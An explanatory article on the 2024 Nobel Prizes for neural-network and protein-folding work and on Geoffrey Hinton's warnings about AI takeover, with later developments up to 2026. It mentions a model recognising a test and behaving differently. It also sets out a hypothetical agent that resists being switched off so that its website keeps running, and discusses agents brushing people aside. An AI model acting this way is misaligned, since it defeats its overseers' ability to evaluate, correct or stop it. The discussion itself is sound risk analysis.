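# The 2024 Nobel Prizes in Stockholm and Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about AI risk

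## What did the two prizes reward, and what had Hinton said about AI before he came to Stockholm?

The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry rewarded work on artificial intelligence (AI). John Hopfield of Princeton University and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto shared the physics prize for research on artificial neural networks, which are programs of many connected units that learn from examples by changing the strengths of their connections. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, received their half of the chemistry prize for a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. By then, Hinton was also one of the best-known critics of AI. He had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, and he warned about them again when he came to Stockholm in December 2024 to collect his prize.

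The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences in Stockholm, which chooses the laureates in physics, chemistry and economic sciences, announced the physics prize on 8 October. It honoured the two men "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks", according to the academy's *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024). They shared 11 million Swedish kronor (about a million dollars) equally. The academy announced the chemistry prize a day later. Half went to David Baker of the University of Washington "for computational protein design", and Hassabis and Jumper shared the other half, a quarter each, "for protein structure prediction" (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *They cracked the code for proteins' amazing structures*, 2024).

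### How a Hopfield network recalls a pattern

Hopfield trained as a physicist and turned to biology around 1970. In 1982 he applied the physics of magnets to neural networks. In a magnetic material, every atom acts as a tiny magnet, neighbouring atoms pull on each other, and the material's total energy depends on how the atoms line up. Hopfield replaced the atoms with units and the pull between them with weights, the numbers that set the strengths of a network's connections and hold what it has learned. Every unit connects to every other, with the same weight in both directions.

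Three units are enough to see it work. Let each unit s take the value +1 or −1. The energy formula in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) then comes to

E = −(w₁₂s₁s₂ + w₁₃s₁s₃ + w₂₃s₂s₃)

The network stores the pattern (+1, +1, −1) when each weight is the product of the two values it joins: w₁₂ = 1, w₁₃ = −1, w₂₃ = −1. A connection is therefore positive if its two units agree and negative if they disagree. This is a version of the Hebb rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that connections between brain cells strengthen when the cells are active together. For the stored pattern, every term in the bracket equals 1, so the energy is −3, the lowest possible.

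Now start the network from a damaged copy, (+1, −1, −1), in which the second unit is wrong. The three terms become −1, +1 and −1, so the energy is +1. The network goes through its units one at a time and flips a unit only if the flip lowers the energy. Flipping the first unit leaves the energy at +1, and so does flipping the third. Flipping the second takes it to −3 and restores the stored pattern, after which no single flip helps and the network stops. Hopfield compared the process to a ball that rolls into the nearest valley of a landscape. (There is a second valley here. The mirror image (−1, −1, +1) also has energy −3, because reversing every sign leaves every product unchanged.)

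The method becomes interesting when the same weights store several patterns and the network finds the one closest to its starting point. With only one pattern, it is a roundabout way to keep a copy. Hopfield estimated that a network can store up to about 15 patterns for every 100 units.

According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024), Hopfield's network had 30 nodes and 435 connections, with fewer than 500 parameters in all. He also tried 100 nodes, but his computer couldn't handle that many. Today's large language models can have more than a trillion parameters, roughly two billion times as many as his network.

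### What Hinton added

A Hopfield network only moves downhill, so it can get stuck in a shallow valley with a deeper one nearby. It also can return only something close to what someone stored. Between 1983 and 1985, Hinton, Terrence Sejnowski (a former doctoral student of Hopfield's) and their colleagues addressed both limitations with a network they called the Boltzmann machine.

They made the units noisy. A unit with a strong input behaves almost as it would in Hopfield's network, while one with a weak input behaves more or less at random, so the network sometimes climbs in energy and escapes from a poor valley. After a long run, the probability of finding it in any given pattern depends only on that pattern's energy:

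P ∝ exp(−E/T)

T, the "temperature", sets the amount of noise. The formula comes from the nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who used it for systems such as gases. In the three-unit example at T = 1, the stored pattern is exp(4), or about 55, times as likely as the damaged one. Three units have eight possible patterns, and the network spends about 47% of its time in the stored pattern, another 47% in its mirror image, and roughly 5% in the other six combined. At T = 4, the stored pattern is only about 2.7 times as likely as the damaged one.

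The other addition was hidden units, which take part in the network but receive no data directly. Weights between pairs of visible units can capture only pairwise relations, and much of the structure in real data is not pairwise. Suppose the data consist of the four three-unit patterns with an odd number of +1s. Any two units agree exactly half the time, so pairwise weights cannot capture the pattern, yet any two values determine the third. A hidden unit connected to all three can represent such a dependence. Hinton gave a more visual example in the slides of his Nobel lecture, *Boltzmann Machines* (2024), where the visible units hold the lines of a flat drawing and the hidden units come to represent the edges of the solid object that might have produced them.

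Nobody has to tell the network what its hidden units should stand for. Its learning rule fits on one line:

change in wᵢⱼ ∝ (how often i and j are on together with data present) − (how often they are on together when the network runs freely)

If two units are on together 80% of the time when the network is shown real images but 50% of the time when it generates its own, the weight between them goes up. Repeating this over many examples makes the images it generates resemble the real ones. Hinton calls the two phases wake and sleep. Learning is slow because the network must settle into equilibrium in both phases before any weight can change.

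A simpler version, the restricted Boltzmann machine, made the idea practical. It has no connections among hidden units or among visible ones, so with data present the hidden units settle in a single step. In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero, Yee-Whye Teh and Ruslan Salakhutdinov stacked these machines, training one on the data, then using the states of its hidden units as data for a second, and so on. This "pretraining" gave a many-layered network good starting weights, which backpropagation then fine-tuned. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams had demonstrated in 1986, uses the chain rule of calculus to work out how much each weight contributed to an error, and then adjusts it. Before pretraining, many researchers thought that dense networks with many layers were too hard to train.

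Researchers soon found other ways to initialize such networks and dropped the stacks. Hinton says the stacks mattered from about 2006 to 2011, and he compares them to an enzyme because they helped the field through a transition and were not needed afterwards. In *Moving boundaries* (2024), the Princeton physicist William Bialek writes that large language models are "very far" from both prizewinning networks and that ChatGPT might have come about without either, though the actual path to it ran through them. The physics prize therefore rewarded the origins of a technology whose current form, the one Hinton worries about, works rather differently.

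### AlphaFold2 and the chemistry prize

Proteins are long chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, and the shape determines what a protein does. The sequence of amino acids is comparatively easy to read, but determining the shape by experiment can take years for a single protein. Since the 1970s researchers had tried, mostly without success, to predict the shape from the sequence. AlphaFold2, which Hassabis and Jumper presented in 2020, is a neural network that makes this prediction. One of its main inputs is the sequences of related proteins from other organisms. If a change at one position tends to accompany a change at another across many species, the two positions probably sit close together in the folded protein. The network learned how these patterns relate to protein shapes by training on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that now holds more than 200,000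 experimentally determined structures.

The case for a chemistry prize rests on what AlphaFold2 achieved. Its makers have used it to predict the structures of virtually all of the 200 million proteins that researchers have identified. By October 2024, more than two million people in 190 countries had used it on problems that include antibiotic resistance and enzymes that break down plastic. The novelty of the science is more debatable. David Jones, a bioinformatician at University College London who collaborated on the first AlphaFold, said in Scientific American's *AI Comes to the Nobels* that he saw no radical change in the underlying science, only an exceptionally good way of putting it together. Bialek adds that prediction was only one part of the protein folding problem. It remains unexplained why proteins fold into definite shapes when random chains of amino acids do not. Baker's half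 of the prize has little to do with this argument or with AI. His group designed a protein unlike any in nature in 2003, and the work the Academy honoured did not use machine learning.

### Was it physics?

Some physicists objected within minutes of the October announcement. Jonathan Pritchard, an astrophysicist at Imperial College London, wrote that the Nobel had been "hit by AI hype", and the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder said the research belonged to computer science. In a Reuters report published by Fast Company Middle East as *Why did the 2024 Nobel for physics go to AI-related research?* (2024), Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, argued that inspiration from physics is not enough, because the laureates neither developed a new theory in physics nor solved a longstanding problem in it. In the same report, the computer scientist Wendy Hall attributed the choice to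 the lack of a Nobel Prize for computer science or mathematics and the committee's wish not to miss out on AI.

The best reply is a result from physics. After 1982, physicists analysed Hopfield's network with tools built for disordered magnets and found that its memory fails abruptly. A very large network settles almost exactly on one of its stored patterns until the ratio of patterns to units passes a critical value, beyond which its final state barely resembles any of them. This is a phase transition in the strict sense, and Bialek concludes that recalling a memory in such a network is a collective phenomenon in the same way that magnetism is. Wettlaufer and Hansson (2024), two former members of the Nobel Committee for Physics, similarly say in *John Wettlaufer and Hans Hansson on the 2024 Nobel Prize* that the award recognises work on how complex patterns and functions emerge in physical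 systems, including brains and electronic circuits.

That answers Giansiracusa fairly well for Hopfield but less well for Hinton. The Boltzmann machine puts an old formula from physics to a new use but reveals little about matter, and the mathematics of backpropagation, the more influential of Hinton's contributions today, comes from calculus. The remaining disagreement is about whether physics is defined by its subject or by a way of asking questions. Hopfield has long held the second view. When the Washington Post asked him about this on the day of the announcement, he answered "What defines the field of physics?", to sustained applause, according to Princeton University's *Princeton's John Hopfield receives Nobel Prize in physics* (2024). He called his Nobel lecture "Physics is a point of view". Hinton did not claim to be a physicist, and on the morning of the announcement he described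 himself as someone "who doesn't really know what field he's in" but wants to understand how the brain works.

### Hinton and Hopfield on AI before December

Hinton had been warning publicly about AI for about a year and a half by then. He had worked part-time at Google for ten years from 2013, becoming a vice president and engineering fellow, according to Fattaruso (2024), in *Leaders in artificial neural network development share 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*. In March 2023, when an interviewer asked him whether AI could wipe out humanity, he replied "It's not inconceivable", according to *Scientists sound AI alarm after winning physics Nobel*, an AFP report in Free Malaysia Today. Two months later he left Google so that he could talk freely about the dangers, though he said the company had acted very responsibly.

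By the autumn of 2024, Hinton thought people might build an AI more intelligent than themselves within five to 20 years, as Gizmodo's *Nobel Prize Goes to Godfathers of AI Who Now Fear Their Work* reported. AI that surpasses even the smartest humans is usually called superintelligence. He had also signed an open letter supporting a California bill that would have made large technology companies liable for catastrophic harm from their models, but the governor vetoed the bill.

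On 8 October, Hinton distinguished two kinds of regret. One is guilt over something you knew to be wrong. The other, which he said he felt, is about something he would do again in the same circumstances but that "may in the end not turn out well" (Physics World, *John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton share the 2024 Nobel Prize for Physics*, 2024). News reports often said, more broadly, that he regretted his life's work.

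Hinton's fullest statement from that day is a telephone interview with Adam Smith of the Nobel Prize website, *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024). Hinton said AI was harder to deal with than climate change in one respect, because everybody knows the remedy for climate change is to stop burning carbon and only the will is lacking, while he had no simple recipe for AI. He was most concerned about what he calls the existential threat, the danger that AI more intelligent than people takes control from them, and he thought people had "the next few years" to find out whether they could deal with it. He said governments could make the big companies put "a lot more of their resources" into safety research, and he named OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as a company that should not be able to give such research low priority.

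Smith asked whether the prize would make a difference. Hinton hoped it would make him "more credible" when he said that language models really do understand what they are saying. Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky call that claim nonsense. Hinton answered that neural networks now handle language far better than anything the Chomsky school has produced. This is strong evidence of what the networks can do, but a linguist could accept all of it and still deny that the word "understand" applies. The question still matters to his warnings because, as Smith put it to him, part of his fear comes from thinking these models are much closer to understanding than many people believe.

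At a University of Toronto press conference the same day, Hinton said he was worried mainly because he could point to hardly any cases in which something less intelligent controls something more intelligent. That is a reason to doubt that people would stay in charge, but it does not show that they would lose control, and Hinton said that "no one really knows" (University of Toronto, *In his words*, 2024). He wanted many of the best young researchers to work on AI safety, and governments to make large companies supply the computing power for it. He also expected AI to bring great benefits, and said he was convinced of them in health care.

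Hopfield, who was 91, was also worried, for somewhat different reasons. He had signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, as its organisers noted in *FLI Statement on Nobel Prize Winners* (Aguirre, 2024). Speaking to Princeton by video link on 8 October, he said that as a physicist he was "very unnerved by something which has no control", and that he did not understand the technology well enough to see its limits. AFP's account, published by CGTN as *Nobel-winning physicist 'unnerved' by AI technology he helped create* (2024), shows that this fear is closely related to his research. His network had demonstrated that many simple units together can do things that no single unit does. For the same reason, a designer cannot be sure which collective properties a large system will have, or whether, as he put it, "some spontaneous but unwanted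 thing is lying hidden in the works". His example was ice-nine, a fictional crystal in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. In the novel, a Nobel-winning physicist devises it to help soldiers cope with mud, and it ends up freezing the world's oceans.

Both laureates looked to biology for a model. Hopfield said that AI is now where gene editing was a few decades ago, when he and other scientists drew up ethical limits for it. In Smith's interview, Hinton admired how biologists at the Asilomar conferences had agreed on ways to handle the risks of their research. But he expected this to be much harder with AI, because it has many more practical uses than the techniques the biologists were trying to control, such as cloning.

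## What did Hinton say in Stockholm in December 2024?

Between 4 and 10 December, Hinton spoke to Swedish decision-makers, journalists, the public and the guests at the Nobel banquet. He repeated much of what he had said in October. He explained his reasoning most fully in the official Nobel interview of 6 December, and summarized the same worries in about 250 words in his banquet speech.

### Two events before Nobel Week

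The first audience, on 4 December, was an invited one. AI Sweden, the country's national centre for applied AI, brought together senior decision-makers and AI scientists from its partner organisations to hear Hinton talk with its senior scientific advisor, Daniel Gillblad. (In University of Toronto's *In photos*, Hinton arrives in Stockholm a day later, but AI Sweden ran the event and is more likely to have the date right.)

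When asked whether anything was still missing for human-level AI, Hinton answered, "Nothing that is crucial," according to AI Sweden (2024). He thought developers might run out of training data, but that models could then reason and generate their own, much as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo did by playing against itself. The comparison works best where answers can be checked reliably. The rules of Go determined who won each game AlphaGo played against itself. Answers in mathematics and programming can be checked in a similar way, but it is less clear how to check them in a field such as politics.

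Hinton also told the audience that journalists frustrated him by conflating different types of risk. He thought regulators should press the largest AI laboratories to invest more in safety, a more specific request than any he made at the banquet six days later. He thought other problems, such as protecting privacy when a model trains on sensitive data, were easier to solve.

The next day he joined a panel on AI, humanity and the future at the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences (IVA). IVA's *Seminar with Professor Geoffrey Hinton* (2024) lists the other panellists as Kia Höök, professor of interaction design at KTH, Stockholm's technical university; Staffan Truvé, co-founder of the security company Recorded Future; and Anders Sandberg of the Institute for Futures Studies. Sandberg, who previously worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had spent years studying existential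 risk, a subject Hinton says he himself came to late. IVA's president, Sylvia Schwaag Serger, interviewed Hinton separately, and IVA published recordings of both conversations.

### The argument in the official interview

In Nobel Prize Outreach's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded on 6 December, Hinton began by distinguishing two kinds of risk. He said short-term risks arise while people are still in charge, mainly because some of them misuse AI. He listed job losses that widen the gap between rich and poor, fake videos that corrupt elections, cyberattacks, and engineered viruses. He said phishing attacks had gone up 1,200% in the previous year, "probably largely" because language models make them more effective. He gave no source for the figure, and the increase alone would not show that language models caused it.

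Viruses worried him because AI would soon make them fairly easy to design, so that "one crazy person can cause endless chaos". He thought the danger grew when developers published the weights of large models, since anyone can then train such a model further for their own purposes. He called this practice "crazy" as well. (Publishing the weights also lets outside researchers study a model, a benefit he did not weigh here.)

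Hinton was less worried about discrimination than many others are. A model that learns from past parole decisions will repeat their racial bias, he said, but its owners can freeze the weights and measure the bias. People change their behaviour when they notice they are being measured. Hinton called this the Volkswagen effect, after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner when they detected an emissions test. He did not expect anyone to build systems with no bias, so his goal was systems much less biased than the ones they replace. Freezing the weights stops a model from changing between tests, but a capable enough model could still recognise a test from its contents and behave differently, so the advantage over people may be smaller than he suggested.

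Hinton based his argument about the existential threat on the claim that people are making things more intelligent than themselves. He said nearly all leading researchers believe this will happen, though they disagree about when. He repeated his point from October that there are few known cases of something less intelligent controlling something more intelligent. The only good example he could think of was a baby controlling its mother. Even there, he said, the gap in intelligence is small, and it took evolution a great deal of effort to give the baby that control.

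Hinton described how neural networks come about to answer the objection that people will build these systems and can build them to obey. Programmers write the code that tells a network how to learn, but the network extracts its structure from data. Nobody programs that structure or knows exactly how it will work. He compared training to raising a child, whom parents can reward and punish but influence mainly by example. The big chatbots learn from all the data their makers can get. He said this includes the diaries of serial killers, which no sensible parent would use to teach a child to read.

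Hinton concluded only that nobody knows what will happen. He said anybody who is sure that it will all be fine or that AI will inevitably take over is "crazy". Because the outcome is uncertain, he wanted a lot of basic research now on whether people can stay in control.

That conclusion is easier to defend than the steps leading to it. Somebody who thinks an AI takeover quite unlikely can still agree that the research is worth funding. The argument from past cases is weaker, because every case Hinton could draw on involves animals. Evolution shaped animals to look after themselves and their offspring, whereas people choose what an AI system learns from and what it is rewarded for. His point about learned structure weakens this objection, since people who choose the training don't directly choose the result. But the objection still has some force, because parents can't program their children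 either, and most children turn out reasonably well.

The baby may also be a more hopeful example than Hinton made it sound. A baby has power over its mother only because she cares about it, which suggests that what the more intelligent party wants matters more than which party is more intelligent. Hinton later moved in this direction with an idea of "maternal" AI. The University of Toronto's *How should we live with AI?* includes a related conference discussion about living alongside AI rather than controlling it.

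His appeal to agreement among leading researchers is somewhat at odds with the rest of the interview. He recalled that almost everybody in computer science had once wrongly dismissed neural networks, and that nearly all geologists had wrongly dismissed continental drift. He advised young researchers to hold on to an unpopular idea until they have worked out why it is wrong, though he admitted that it usually is. At the banquet he told the Swedish broadcaster SVT that growing up as an atheist in a Christian school had prepared him for this, according to University of Toronto's *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton receives Nobel medal, diploma at Stockholm ceremony*. By his own account, then, the researchers' agreement about superintelligence is weak evidence, though they may still be right.

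### When he expected AI to surpass people

The interviewer asked how much time was left before AI outsmarts people. Hinton guessed there was "a 50% chance" that AI would become smarter than people in five to 20 years. It might take much longer, he said, and it was "just possible" that it would happen a bit sooner. He then corrected the range to four to 19 years, because five to 20 had been his guess a year earlier.

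The correction only accounts for the year that had passed. Five to 20 years from December 2023 and four to 19 years from December 2024 both run from the end of 2028 to the end of 2043. So by this measure, Hinton had not become more worried about timing. He also left close to half of the probability outside that window, presumably most of it on later dates. News reports that gave the range without the 50% made him sound surer than he was.

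The earliest part of Hinton's window is now close. Field (2026) covered the November 2026 Hinton Lectures in Toronto, where Hinton and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano spoke. The headline of her account, *'Sock puppets'*, mentions "a three-year alarm bell". Three years from those lectures would be late 2029.

In the same interview, Hinton said he wished he had been concerned about the existential threat sooner. He had always thought superintelligence was a long way off and that people could worry about it later. He noted that in the early 1950s the mathematician Alan Turing had hinted, in about one sentence, at what might follow once machines became smarter than people.

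### The press conference on 7 December

At 9.30 the next morning, Hinton met the press at the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences with the laureates in chemistry and economics, as scheduled in Nobel Prize Outreach's *Nobel Week 2024 information for media* (2024). Only accredited journalists could attend, but the academy broadcast the event live on its website, according to its *Press conference with the 2024 Laureates in Physics, Chemistry and Economic Sciences* (2024). Hopfield did not take part. Asia Business Daily (2024) reported that when Hinton was asked whether superhuman AI was possible, he said yes and added that he and his colleagues had always believed it would come. He returned to his rounder estimate of five to 20 years.

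As in October, Hinton said he felt no guilt about his research and would do it again, according to a Canadian Press report, CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024). But he also said that superintelligence was coming faster than he had expected, which might make the work "unfortunate", and that he wished he had thought about safety earlier. These statements are consistent, because someone in the 1980s who expected superintelligence to be very far off had little reason to stop working on small neural networks, but could still have started thinking about safety long before 2023.

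His most pessimistic remarks that morning concerned a short-term risk, lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human deciding each attack. "There isn't going to be any regulation there," he said, noting that European AI rules exempt military uses. GMA Network's *Nobel laureates urge strong AI regulation*, an AFP report, quotes him as saying that governments "are unwilling to regulate themselves" in this area. He described an arms race among the major arms suppliers, naming the United States, China, Russia, Britain and Israel. The Canadian Press report adds that he included the host country, saying "possibly even Sweden, though I don't know".

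The exemption he mentioned is real, but governments may still accept limits. They have banned other weapons by treaty, including chemical and biological ones. An arms race makes such a treaty harder to reach because a country that holds back may fall behind its rivals. In June 2026, Hinton said that Russia's war against Ukraine had changed his mind about military uses of AI, as Jucan (2026) reported in *Unul din „nașii AI” afirmă că războiul din Ucraina l-a făcut să…*.

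### A lecture without warnings

On Sunday 8 December, Hinton and Hopfield gave their Nobel lectures in the Aula Magna, Stockholm University's main auditorium. Anyone could register to attend for free or watch the live stream, according to the Nobel Prize website's lecture page, *Geoffrey Hinton*. Hinton said he was about to do "something very foolish" by explaining a complicated technical idea to a general audience without equations. He then talked about Boltzmann machines and what became of them, and did not mention the dangers of AI.

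One remark in the lecture is relevant to his warnings. According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Nobel Prize Lecture*, Hinton called backpropagation, which he said all neural networks now use, "rather implausible" as a theory of how the brain works. It needs a backward pass through the network that carries a different kind of quantity from the forward pass. Two days earlier, in the official interview, he had said that neural networks work very much like people do and will therefore "be like us".

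He can hold both views. Brains and artificial networks both learn from experience and store what they learn in the strengths of many connections, even if they adjust those strengths differently. This similarity is enough to support his claim that nobody programs what a network learns. It gives less support to the idea that AI systems will have goals like people's, which would need a separate argument.

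Hinton ended the lecture on an optimistic note about neuroscience, saying he still expects that the brain will turn out to use sleep for "unlearning", as a Boltzmann machine does. The next day he joined the recording of Nobel Minds, the televised discussion among the year's laureates.

### What the organisers said at the ceremony

King Carl XVI Gustaf presented the prizes on 10 December in the Stockholm Concert Hall. Meetings International put the number of guests at about 1,560. Two speakers cautioned about AI before Hinton received his medal, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing "short-term profits" in Nobel Prize acceptance speech*.

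Astrid Söderbergh Widding, who chaired the board of the Nobel Foundation, opened the ceremony. The year's peace prize had gone to Nihon Hidankyo, an organisation of Japanese atomic bomb survivors, and she linked its work to the physics prize by citing the bomb as a reminder that basic research can also be put to harmful uses. She still defended free fundamental research. She said the "unimaginable consequences" that genetic technologies and AI "may perhaps introduce" could be managed only through "truthful, rule-based international collaboration". Ellen Moons, who chaired the Nobel Committee for Physics, presented Hopfield and Hinton. She said that neural networks can help people get fast answers, but that everyone shares a responsibility to ensure they are used safely and ethically.

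Both cautions are milder than Hinton's. Moons spoke of how people use AI, which covers much of what Hinton calls short-term risks but leaves out the risk of people losing control of it. Söderbergh Widding's "unimaginable consequences" could include loss of control, but she did not mention it. The comparison with the atomic bomb also fits misuse better, because a bomb has no aims of its own. Still, Hinton was hardly at odds with his hosts when he raised the dangers of AI that evening.

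### The banquet speech

The banquet followed in Stockholm City Hall, where laureates give short and often funny speeches. *A witty two minutes*, a Nobel Prize newsletter about these speeches, says Hinton's "painted a dark picture". The full text, which BetaKit printed, has three paragraphs, one each on the benefits of AI, the short-term risks and the existential threat.

In the first, Hinton told the guests that the physics and chemistry committees had recognised dramatic progress in a new form of AI. He said this AI is better at modelling human intuition than human reasoning, and that it will provide knowledgeable assistants who raise productivity in almost all industries. This would be "a wonderful advance for all humanity" if people can share the benefits equally. The condition matters because he had said in the official interview that people do not share such gains equally. It is also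 the speech's only hint of his worry about jobs.

The second paragraph separates harms that have already arrived from those that may come soon. Hinton's examples of existing harms were divisive echo chambers, created by offering people content that makes them indignant, mass surveillance by authoritarian governments, and phishing by criminals. The harms that may come soon were "terrible new viruses" and lethal autonomous weapons. The paragraph leaves out fake videos, biased decisions and the publication of model weights, all of which he had discussed four days earlier.

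Hinton devoted the last paragraph of his speech to the existential threat, which "will arise when we create digital beings that are more intelligent than ourselves". He said that "we have no idea whether we can stay in control", but he did not say that AI will take control. He gave no date or probability.

Hinton's next sentence is the most contentious. "We now have evidence", he said, that if companies motivated by short-term profits create these beings, "our safety will not be the top priority". Read literally, this is close to true by definition, because a company that puts short-term profit first is not putting safety first. Evidence would help establish whether the companies building the most advanced AI are like that, but Hinton offered none in the speech and named no company.

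Hinton probably had OpenAI in mind, at least in part. In October he had singled it out over safety research, and on the day the academy announced the physics prize he had said that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had turned out to be much less concerned with safety than with profits. His complaint about developers who publish the weights of large models may also be evidence, as may his view at AI Sweden that the largest laboratories needed regulatory pressure before they would invest enough in safety. These complaints are about particular decisions and do not show that every profit-seeking company would behave the same way. When Hinton left Google, he said it had acted very responsibly.

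In the speech, Hinton asked governments and international organisations to give all the short-term risks "urgent and forceful attention", and asked researchers to urgently find out how to prevent the new beings "from wanting to take control". The word "wanting" matters because research on locks, monitoring and off-switches would try to restrain a system whatever its aims, whereas Hinton asked for systems that don't aim to take control. That fits his example of the mother, whom a baby can control only because of what she wants.

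He proposed no specific law and no halt to development, and he did not say who should pay for the research. In October and again at AI Sweden, he had wanted the big companies to be made to pay for it. A two-minute speech leaves little room for policy, and a general appeal is easier for a hall full of guests to accept. But on lethal autonomous weapons, he was asking for attention from the same governments he had described three days earlier as unwilling to regulate themselves.

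## Did the other laureates agree, and what have 2025 and 2026 shown?

Hinton argued about AI with five other laureates on Nobel Minds, which Zeinab Badawi of the BBC hosted in the Bernadotte Library of the Royal Palace on Monday 9 December 2024, according to UFO No More's *Crown Princess Victoria and Prince Daniel take part in Nobel Minds 2024* (2024). Meetings International reports that BBC World News and Swedish Television co-produce the programme. Hassabis and Baker were chemistry laureates. Gary Ruvkun had shared the medicine prize for discovering microRNAs, tiny molecules that help regulate genes. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson had shared the economics prize for research on why some countries are richer than others.

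The panellists disagreed about how capable AI already was, whether people could lose control of it, whether its owners were the bigger danger, and who would do anything about the risks, though none of them called AI unimportant. Coconote's machine-made transcript of the programme does not label the speakers. The host's cues identify Hinton, Hassabis and Ruvkun at the important points, but they identify Baker only by elimination and leave some doubt about which economist was talking.

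### How soon will AI surpass people?

Hinton told Badawi that machines had already "bettered" people in one respect. He described GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models, as "like a not very good expert at everything". He said it knew far more than any one person, yet stored that knowledge in about a trillion connections, compared with a brain's 100 trillion. He admitted that it made things up, but Ruvkun thought this was a poor reason to look down on it, since people also spread plenty of falsehoods.

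Hassabis said he disagreed with Hinton, because the systems of 2024 were still weak at planning, reasoning, imagination and creativity. They could both be right, since Hinton had been talking about how much the systems knew and Hassabis about what they could do with that knowledge. Hassabis also expected rapid improvement. Acemoglu was more doubtful about timing. Interviewed by Partridge for *No need to run from the robots* after the rise of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, he said he did not think general intelligence was achievable within five to ten years, and that he saw no model reasoning at a human level.

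In mathematics, Hassabis's description is now badly out of date. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. The model fully solved 63% of them and solved special cases of another 27%, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). About 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a long enough search can sometimes find, whereas a general proof needs an argument. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made no progress on roughly nine in ten, but no human mathematician has a comparable record.

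Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used internal versions of the company's Claude models. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) calls the best AI systems "superhuman" at finding solutions to open mathematical problems.

Creativity is harder to judge than the number of proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer called OpenAI's solutions to two problems "deeply creative". He thought the problems "could not be farther apart", yet in the solutions he found his favourite trick, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics, and two papers that use it. The model had found new uses for an existing tool. Much of human mathematics is like that, and Sauer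 himself repeats the old joke that mathematicians have only a few tricks each.

Hassabis proposes a higher standard, which is whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The results of 2026 don't meet that standard, because people had already posed the problems.

If anything, Hinton was too cautious about mathematics. *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in May 2026 he predicted AI would surpass the world's best mathematicians within a decade. Six months later, AI had helped prove a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years, although their job also includes deciding which questions are worth asking.

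His reasoning, which follows what he said at AI Sweden in 2024, has held up better than the date he gave. In mathematics an AI can make conjectures, test them and learn from the failures, and he expects language models to do something similar in other fields. If a model reasons from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another, it has found a mistake to learn from. But the contradiction does not show which belief is wrong, and in a field like medicine somebody may have to run a trial to find out.

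Hassabis now expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, sooner than he did in early 2025. In April 2025 he gave it a 50% chance of arriving within five to ten years, or by 2030 to 2035, according to TIME. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that by October 2026 he expected it in two to three years, or around 2028 to 2029. The two forecasts aren't quite comparable, because the second didn't include a probability. His new dates fall at the start of the window that Hinton gave in Stockholm, four to 19 years from December 2024.

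Acemoglu remains skeptical of AI's promises, but in August 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that people who refuse to accept that AI has any capabilities are "very unproductive". He was equally critical of those who are sure AI will be good for everybody.

### Would people stay in control?

The most direct objection to Hinton came from a laureate who offered "a contrarian view" and who appears, by elimination, to have been Baker. He said people have always built things that outdo them, such as cars that move faster, computers that calculate better, and Hassabis's programs that win at Go and chess. He said people accept this, and he did not think they worried about losing control. Badawi pointed out that an aeroplane still has a human pilot.

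Hinton answered a little later that future systems will be agents, which act in the world instead of only answering questions. People will give them goals, he said, and the systems may decide they can achieve those goals better "if they just brush us aside".

An AI agent can be dangerous even when its goal is harmless. Suppose a company tells an agent to keep a website running without interruption. An engineer who can switch the agent off could interrupt the website, so a capable enough agent has a reason to stop the engineer, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive or to rule. A car has no such reason because it isn't pursuing anything. A Go program pursues a goal but can only place stones on a board. Hinton's examples in 2025 were agents that spend money with a user's credit card or make decisions with other agents, and he called them "a lot more worrisome" than systems that only make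 suggestions, according to TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*.

This deals with Baker's examples, but it does not show that real agents will push people aside. The company could also train its agent to let the engineer switch it off. A lot depends on whether the training still works in situations nobody tested.

In Stockholm, Hinton advised training AI much as one raises a child, mainly by showing it good behaviour. Anthropic has since tested something close to this on older Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found that it helped to train a model on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents that explain how Claude should act and why. When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training directly on cases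 like those in the test also improved the score, but not results on separate audits.

So good examples help, but a model can learn the right answers to familiar cases without behaving better elsewhere. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside the models, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Hinton's advice looks sensible on this evidence, but following it would not be enough to make a superintelligence safe.

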